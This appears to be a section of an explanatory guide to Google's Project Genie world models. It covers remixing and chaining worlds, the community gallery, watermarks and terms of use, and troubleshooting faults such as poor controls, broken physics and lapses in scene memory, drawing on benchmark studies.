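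Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that exaggerates how much of an advance on Genie 3 freeform edits are, such as new weather, people or objects. Google DeepMind had announced much the same abilities for Genie 3 in 2025. Text camera directions and talking characters seem to be the clearer additions. It isn't clear whether Genie 3 in the app accepts any request or only certain kinds.

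The table gives illustrative requests for the underwater library. The last column shows the models for which Google has described each kind of change.

| Kind of change | Illustrative request | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | A storm stirs up the water. | Genie 3 and Genie 4 |
| A new object or character | A diver swims in from the left. | Genie 3 and Genie 4 |
| Camera | Move the camera above the bookshelves. | Genie 4 |
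| Dialogue | The diver asks the shark for directions. | Genie 4 |
| An event with several steps | The diver opens a chest, takes out a map and swims away. | Genie 4 |

When an event has several steps, Genie 4 uses a Gemini model to plan their order and adjust it if the user asks for something else. Gangwar also reports that characters can react in real time to what happens around them, so the diver might turn to look at a falling bookshelf without a separate request.

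Typing a seven-word request such as "A diver swims in from the left" takes about 10 seconds at 40 words a minute, which is a sixth of a one-minute session. The W, A, S and D keys also steer the character, so the user presumably can't steer with them while typing. It makes sense to keep requests short and to stop the shark somewhere safe before typing.

An event requested during a session probably won't carry over to a revisit, because it wasn't part of the original prompts. A user who wants a diver, for example, to be there from the start can add one to the environment description and make a remix.

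### Reworking worlds with the Project Genie agent

The Project Genie agent can also help with remixes. For example, a user could tell it "the library feels too tidy" and let it work out which sentences to change.

A user might also ask the agent to change a world's structure, soundtrack or rules. A structural change could add a second floor to the library. With Genie 4, organ music could replace the sound of bubbles. The model can generate both changes directly as pictures or sound.

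Rules are likely to be harder. Suppose a door should open only after the shark has found ten books. The agent can put that rule in the prompt, but something has to count the books, and the tenth may look exactly like the ninth. Genie stores no count, although the Gemini models might keep one.

Tejas Kulkarni, a research director at Google, expects future systems to combine the two approaches. In a briefing that TechCrunch reported and Slashdot quoted, Kulkarni predicted "hybrid world models" in which Gemini writes code and text that Genie takes in as it simulates the world. A short piece of code could then count the books reliably while Genie generated the library. This prediction doesn't show that the current agent can do so.

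It is safest to ask the agent for one change at a time, for the same reason as when editing prompts by hand. When an agent rewrites the whole description in response to a small complaint, users cannot easily tell which change had an effect. If the agent shows the new prompts, users can compare them with the old ones before generating.

### Linking several worlds

World chaining links Genie 3 worlds together, continuing from one to another. Remixing starts again from the prompts, so the two should preserve different things.

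Google hasn't publicly explained how chaining works. One simple method would be to use the last frame of one world as the starting image for the next. If the goldfish finished the first session in front of a cave, the second could begin with the same goldfish and cave. Four three-minute worlds chained together would last 12 minutes.

With this method, the new world would match the old one more closely in front of the goldfish than behind it, because the last frame shows the cave but not the reef the goldfish has just crossed. Unless the model also received earlier frames, it would have to generate a new reef when the user turned round. Chaining may therefore work better for a one-way journey than for a round trip.

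Users can try something similar by hand if they download the video, take a still from the end and upload it as the starting image for a new world, with a prompt that describes what comes next. This should work with Genie 3 or Genie 4 if the app accepts the image.

### Publishing worlds in the community gallery

The gallery has changed from a Google showcase into a place for users to share their worlds. At launch, Rivas and colleagues described its worlds as "curated". By October, Google's help page described a gallery of worlds created by Project Genie users. The November update added a community gallery for publishing.

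The gallery can hold a recording of a Genie world and the prompts behind it, but there is no finished map to upload, as there would be for a video game level. Two people who generate a new world from the same entry should expect different worlds, and both may differ from the recording. Somebody who publishes a world because of a particular cave should mention the cave in the prompt, or visitors may not find it.

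For people without a subscription, the gallery works much like a video site. Subscribers can use it to learn how a prompt works by changing one part of it and comparing the result with the original.

A remix builds on a world's prompts, which can include an uploaded photo, and Google hasn't made clear whether other people can see or reuse that photo once the world is published. Even if they can't, the world's opening view may look almost the same as the photo. It is therefore better not to publish a world made from a personal photo, such as a picture of the user's living room.

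### Watermarks and terms of use

All video and audio generated in Project Genie carries SynthID, according to the Google DeepMind statement that overfeed.news reported in November. SynthID, Google's watermark for AI-generated content, consists of small changes to the pictures or sound that people don't notice but software can detect. The statement covers the whole app, so it applies to both Genie 3 and Genie 4.

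The watermark is invisible, so viewers need a detector to find it. This matters most when someone posts a video of a realistic world, such as one with floodwater around the Golden Gate Bridge. A visible "AI-generated" caption would help far more people.

The SynthID watermark also doesn't identify who deserves credit for a remix. Google presents it only as a sign that AI generated the material. If one person writes the prompt for the reef and another replaces the goldfish with a shark, both videos carry the watermark, but viewers can't tell from it who had the original idea.

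In September, before the community gallery opened, the Google Labs FAQ had no separate rules for published or remixed worlds. It didn't cover whether a remix must credit the original, whether a creator can forbid remixes, or what happens to remixes if the creator deletes the original. It did warn that the content policy could change with limited notice, so users should check the current version before they publish. Until Google sets out clearer rules, it's sensible for users to publish only prompts they're happy for others to copy.

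Under the general terms for Google Labs tools, which also apply to remixes, Google collects what users enter and what the tools produce, and uses this data to develop its products and machine-learning models. Google may therefore use a remix's new prompts and the resulting video, unless the user has turned off the tool's history.

Users can delete their data by clicking "More" at the top right of Project Genie and then "Delete Data". Google's instructions don't mention copies or remixes made by other people, and deleting data can't remove a video that somebody has already downloaded. Anyone who finds their own work or likeness in another person's world can use "Report legal issue" in the same menu. Project Genie isn't listed on the form, so the user has to click "See more products" and then "Other".

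## How sessions go wrong and how to find the cause

A bad session can result from the sketch, the world model or the connection, and one symptom can have several causes. For example, if a character doesn't respond to the W key, it may be too small in the preview for the model to identify, or the key press may be arriving late. The table lists the common faults. Some of the remedies come from Google's help page, one comes from TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3* (2025), and another follows from a finding in *WorldRoamBench* (Xu, Sui and colleagues, 2026), which compares Genie 3 with 11 other world models.

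| What the user sees | Probable cause | What to try | Basis for the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world doesn't match the preview or photo | The world model departs from the picture | Revisit the world, or describe the missing details in the text | Suggestion |
| Signs have garbled lettering | The model draws text poorly | Put the exact wording in the prompt | TechTalks |
| The character runs backwards | The model gets the direction of movement wrong | Press the spacebar | Google |
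| The character ignores the keys | The model hasn't clearly identified the character | Centre the character in the photo, or make the scene more game-like | Google |
| The character walks through walls | No fixed rule makes walls solid | In first person, give the character something to hold | Xu and colleagues |
| The picture gets darker | Small errors build up | Start a new session | Suggestion |
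| Objects change while out of view | The model fails to match earlier frames | Return sooner, or describe the object in the prompt | Suggestion |
| Objects collide or fall wrongly | The model predicts pictures without calculating forces | Choose a world that doesn't depend on exact collisions | Suggestion |
| The controls are slow or the picture is blocky | The connection, the world model or busy servers | Use a network cable, or try at a quieter time | Suggestion |

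As with a remix, revisiting the world two or three times helps to tell bad luck from a problem with the prompts.

### A world that doesn't match its preview

Google warns on its help page that Genie 3 can't always follow prompts and images closely, although Rivas and colleagues presented the preview as a way to get "more precise control" over a world. Gizmodo quoted a similar warning at launch that worlds "might not look completely true-to-life".

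The timing of the mismatch helps identify its cause. If the world looks wrong as soon as navigation starts, the world model has departed from the picture. If it looks right until the user turns around, the model had to fill in something the picture didn't show, and a more detailed text prompt is more likely to help.

The background is more likely to go wrong than the main character or object, according to *WMEval*, an independent study by Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026). The team, from the University of California San Diego and the game engine company Unity, built nine scenes in Unity's engine. They carried out matching actions in the engine and in six world models, including Project Genie, usually five times per test, and compared the results. They ran each model only on the tests that suited its controls, and a person had to steer Project Genie by hand. The study came out in October 2026,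 before Genie 4 reached the app, so its results are for Genie 3.

Hu and colleagues had an AI judge score how well each generated world matched its description. In a scene with a yellow sports car on a tree-lined highway, Project Genie got a perfect 1.00 for the car in third person but only 0.76 for the surroundings. People also rated the worlds, and their ratings agreed closely with the judge's.

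Bellan's photo tests for TechCrunch fit this pattern, since Project Genie animated the stuffed toy but rearranged the office. A user who needs a particular background should check it as soon as the world starts, even if the character looks right.

### A character that runs backwards or ignores the keys

When a character runs backwards, Google recommends pressing the spacebar to reset it and regain control. The same key makes the character jump, so this is risky on a narrow ledge. Google doesn't explain why it works, but the jump may interrupt the run and give the model new frames to continue from.

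Bellan compared the steering to "a shopping cart with a broken wheel". Fruchter replied that the team knew about the app's shortcomings and hoped to give users more control over actions and environments. Jay Peters of The Verge had similar trouble on a racetrack. Whitwam's launch report for Ars Technica and Gizmodo's launch report don't describe their own test sessions, so they add little evidence about how well the controls work.

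Xu and colleagues measured the problem by giving each model an opening image and a fixed series of key presses lasting 10 to 60 seconds, then using software to work out from the video how the camera had moved. Of their 1,006 tests, 648 checked how well the model followed the keys. They don't say that they used Project Genie, but they describe Genie 3 as publicly accessible, and in June 2026 the public could use it through the app.

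In first person, Genie 3's movement exactly matched the keys only 62% of the time, compared with about 91% for the best models. Another 16% of the time it was partly right, for example moving forward as instructed but also turning. The remaining 22% of the time, the movement didn't match the command at all.

Yet Genie 3 scored 89 out of 100 for the overall shape of its path. Xu and colleagues explain that a model can fail to respond to a key press, then overcompensate and still follow roughly the right route. Bellan's zigzag walk to the doorway sounds much like this.

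Slow controls can't account for most of these errors. Each test included at most two changes of key. If the first key press and both changes each took half a second to have an effect, the movement would be wrong for 1.5 seconds, which is 10% of a 15-second test or 2.5% of a 60-second test.

The third-person tests also checked whether there was still a character to control. Genie 3 passed in 84% of 476 tests. A test could fail because the character disappeared, jumped to another place or suddenly changed size, or because the software lost track of it.

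Several of the study's lead authors work at Alibaba, which makes Happy Oyster, one of Genie 3's rivals in the comparison. The results don't consistently favour Happy Oyster. Genie 3 ranked highest overall in first person, and Happy Oyster ranked highest in third person.

Control can also vary greatly between worlds. Hu and colleagues scored how closely the motion in the picture followed the commanded direction, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the opposite direction. Project Genie averaged 0.99 and 0.98 in two scenes but −0.33 in another, where the player rolls a white ball among ramps, obstacles and smaller balls. LingBot-World, a rival model, scored 1.00 in the same scene, so the task was possible.

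A user can narrow down the cause by going to open ground and holding W for two seconds. If the character moves correctly but late, the problem is delay. If it moves the wrong way, the model is mapping the key to the wrong movement. If it doesn't move at all, the user can try a larger, more central character in the same environment. If the new character responds normally, the old one was probably the problem.

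### Characters that walk through walls

Bellan's characters walked through walls or other solid objects several times. Genie 3 has no collision rule that makes walls solid, so it has to predict that a character will stop, and sometimes it predicts that the character will keep going.

Xu and colleagues tested this by steering characters towards obstacles, slopes and steps. Genie 3 did best, passing about 62% of the first-person tests of basic mechanics, which covered collisions, passing through objects, deformation and gravity. Happy Oyster passed about 46%, and none of the ten openly released models reached 8%. An ordinary walk should go wrong less often, because the researchers were deliberately trying to cause failures.

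Xu and colleagues also noticed that in Genie 3's first-person view, the character was less likely to go through walls when the picture showed something in its hand, such as a cup or a weapon. Saying in the prompt that the character was human didn't fully make up for a missing object. They suspect that the model relies partly on visual patterns from its training data. Many first-person games show the player's hands or weapon, and players in those games usually can't walk through walls, so the model may have learned to associate visible hands or weapons with solid walls.

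A user could try this in Project Genie by writing, for example, "The explorer holds a lantern" and checking that the lantern is visible in the preview. This may reduce the problem, but it can't guarantee solid walls.

A wall that correctly blocks the character can also look like a control fault, because the character stops while the user is still pressing W. Xu and colleagues point out that a model that correctly stops movement at a wall may score worse on following commands. Turning away from the wall and trying again can help show whether the controls are at fault.

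### Physics that fails

Genie 3 is better at making a single event look plausible than at getting a series of events right. Hu and colleagues tested this with a chain reaction in which a ball rolls into the leg of a platform, the platform tips over, another ball falls off it, and a row of dominoes topples. They also used a version in which the first ball only clips the leg and another in which it misses the platform and hits the dominoes directly.

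An AI judge watched the videos and answered multiple-choice questions about what happened and why. It correctly answered 90% of the questions about individual causes in Project Genie's videos, compared with 100% for Unity's. But Project Genie got the whole chain right in only 3 of 15 attempts, while Unity did in 13 of 15. All three of Project Genie's successes came from the version in which the platform tips over, and the other two versions failed all ten times.

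With only 15 attempts, Project Genie's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 48%, but chance is unlikely to explain the large gap between Project Genie and Unity. The test also slightly favored Project Genie, because the judge could look for each event anywhere in its video, not just at the correct moment.

The same study found errors that a casual user might miss:

- **Driving:** Project Genie's car made the turn but overshot the correct endpoint by about 9.4 metres. Its momentum and energy were wrong by about 26% on average.
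- **Billiards:** The ball finished about 0.8 metres from the correct position, and the error in momentum and energy was about 27%. The same method gave an error of only 4.9% for Unity's own video, so the measuring software can't explain most of the difference.
- **Shadows:** Individual shadows looked fairly stable, but the shadows of different objects implied sun directions about 66 degrees apart.

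This need not spoil a walk through the alpine meadow, but it matters more in a world where the user has to hit a target with a ball or knock down a tower in a particular order. When such a world fails, asking for "realistic physics" in the prompt probably won't help much, because the model still has to predict each collision from pictures.

The errors also matter for training robots. According to TechTalks, Genie 3's lead researchers accepted in 2025 that success in a simulation couldn't guarantee success in the real world, but said that failure could reveal an unreliable agent. The domino results suggest that failures can be misleading too, because a robot might do everything right and still fail when the simulated objects behave wrongly.

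### A picture that gets darker or softer

Google says that it is working on the occasional darkening of streams, but it doesn't suggest a remedy.

A world can also get darker for ordinary reasons, such as the user walking under trees. The best check for drift is to return to something pale that was visible at the start, such as a white wall. If the wall is now grey in the same light, the picture has probably drifted.

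Poor streaming can make the picture blocky or blurred, but this may clear up within seconds, while drift tends to get worse. If the downloaded recording looks clean where the live picture was blocky, the connection was probably the cause.

Xu and colleagues used a program trained on human ratings to track how attractive the picture was, though they didn't measure darkening directly. On average across 117 one-minute first-person tests, Genie 3's worst three-second stretch scored about 20% below its best, the smallest drop of the 12 models. Some of that drop may not be a fault, since a close-up of a plain wall will probably score lower than a view of mountains.

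Starting a new session is the only obvious way to clear accumulated errors, so someone who wants a good recording of a particular view should go there early in the session.

### Scenery that changes while the user looks away

Bellan tested the model's memory by returning to places it had already generated and found that they mostly stayed the same. In one world, a cat was exploring a desk. When Bellan turned back to the right side of the desk, a second mug had appeared, but this happened only once.

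In a Genie 3 demonstration that Parker-Holder and Fruchter presented in 2025, a character paints a wall, turns away and looks back, and the paint is still in the same place. Genie 3 can therefore preserve such a detail, but Bellan's mug shows that it doesn't always do so.

Xu and colleagues tested this more systematically. In the memory tests, key presses moved the user away from a place and back, for example forward and then backward. Software built a rough 3D model of the scene from each half of the video and compared the two. The table shows Genie 3's average first-person scores.

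| Length of the test | Memory score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Up to 15 seconds | 80 |
| Over 15 and up to 30 seconds | 72 |
| Over 30 and up to 60 seconds | 62 |

Genie 3 scored highest of the 12 models at every test length. But its score fell by 23% between the shortest and longest tests, even though all the tests fit within the one-minute memory that Google claims. Its memory therefore seems to become less reliable well before that limit.

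The test compares shapes, so it could miss a curtain that changed from red to blue, and perhaps something as small as Bellan's mug. Its scores aren't percentages of objects remembered.

Large camera turns can also cause trouble. In the billiards scene, Hu and colleagues scored how well the main object kept its identity. Project Genie got 76% when the camera moved a limited amount, but only 30% after a full 360-degree turn. In a scene with a mirrored ball, it scored 85% after a full turn, so the billiards result doesn't apply to every world.

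Genie 3's sessions last three minutes, but the results from Xu and colleagues stop at 60 seconds. *LongWM-Bench* (2026) notes that most existing evaluations also stop at about 60 seconds, and uses tests of 60 to 180 seconds to examine whether worlds stay consistent for longer.

### A landmark test that users can run

A user can test the model's memory without special software by leaving a landmark and coming back to it. One version of this test keeps the distance the same each time and changes only how long the landmark stays out of view.

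1. Choose a landmark near the starting point, such as the log cabin in the meadow. Look at it for five seconds and note three details that aren't in the prompt, such as the number of window panes, the colour of the curtains and the position of the chimney.
2. Turn away and walk for five seconds. Then stop, still facing away, until the landmark has been out of view for the chosen time.
3. Turn round, walk back and compare the details.
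4. Download the recording and compare a still from before the walk with one from after it.
5. Repeat the test in new sessions, with absences of 5, 20 and 40 seconds. Run each one at least three times.

The details must not be in the prompt, because the model could then reproduce them without remembering the earlier frames.

Steering back by eye is best, because pressing W for five seconds and then S for five seconds may not return the character to the same place. Xu and colleagues warn that this can make a model appear to forget a scene when it has only failed to return to the right viewpoint. A cabin can also look different from another angle, so the two stills should show it from roughly the same side.

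The test also needs a comparison in which the user watches the landmark for 40 seconds without turning away. If the windows still change, turning away can't be the cause. The picture is drifting, and the windows would probably have changed during a walk too.

In a three-minute Genie 3 session, the user can add a 90-second absence, which is longer than the one-minute memory. Details that usually survive 40 seconds but not 90 would fit Google's description. The shorter absences are a better choice for Genie 4 users, since it isn't clear how long their sessions last.

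Each new session generates a different world, so the user has to choose new details every time. Repeating the test within one session wouldn't solve this, because the model gets new frames of the landmark each time the user returns to it.

A few runs can reveal a serious problem, but they can't prove that the memory is reliable. A model that succeeded only 37% of the time would pass three tests in a row about 5% of the time. To be 95% confident that the success rate was at least 90%, the user would need 29 successes in a row.

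The test also can't show whether the model has an internal map, or whether it remembers anything invisible, such as a locked door.

### Does Genie 4 remember its worlds?

The known issues on Google's help page concern Genie 3. For Genie 4, Google DeepMind lists camera latency, complex physical interactions, audio precision and long-term permanence among the remaining problems. The new model therefore still has the main weaknesses of the old one, and its sound can also go wrong. Gangwar reported that Google had announced more realistic physics and human movement, but the studies by Xu and Hu came out too early to test this in the app.

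Popular AI questioned Genie 4's memory on 30 October 2026, three days after Google announced the model, asking whether it maintains a reliable world or mainly predicts what the world should look like next. The article drew on three observations that viewers of Google's demonstration videos had posted on the discussion site Hacker News.

In a scene with a dragon, a second castle appeared as the camera moved. This is the weakest of the three examples because the castle may have stood in an area the camera hadn't shown before, in which case Genie 4 was extending the world. The second castle would be a memory error only if the same spot had been empty earlier.

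Viewers also saw a castle tower change from square to round between about 0:29 and 0:40 in the video. This is harder to excuse, because a tower shouldn't change shape. But the timestamps don't show how long Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent. Popular AI notes that Google shortened its demonstration sequences, so more than 11 seconds of the session may have passed between the two views.

In the most revealing example, a motorcyclist in Hong Kong starts without a helmet and later has one, even though Google's published prompt asked for a rider with no helmet. The later frames contradict both the earlier frames and the prompt, so a short memory can't be the whole explanation. Genie 4 may have followed a stronger pattern from its training data, in which most motorcyclists presumably wear helmets.

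These observations can't show how often Genie 4 fails, because they came from viewers who were looking for mistakes. Popular AI acknowledges that they aren't a controlled test. The videos themselves can't show this either, because Google chose and edited them.

The critique is right that the demonstrations don't show that the model reliably remembers a world, and Google admits that objects and details can drift. Genie 4 probably has some memory, though. Genie 3 kept much of a scene's shape for up to a minute in tests by Xu and colleagues, and its successor is unlikely to have lost that ability altogether.

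Popular AI proposes tests that would give a better answer. A tester could put an object behind a wall, leave and return, or repeat the same collision under different conditions. An AI agent could pick up an object, put it down somewhere else and come back to it after doing other things. The tester would run each test many times and count both failures and successes. Moving the object is a particularly good test because the model would fail if it generated the most likely version of the original scene and would pass only if it retained the user's change.
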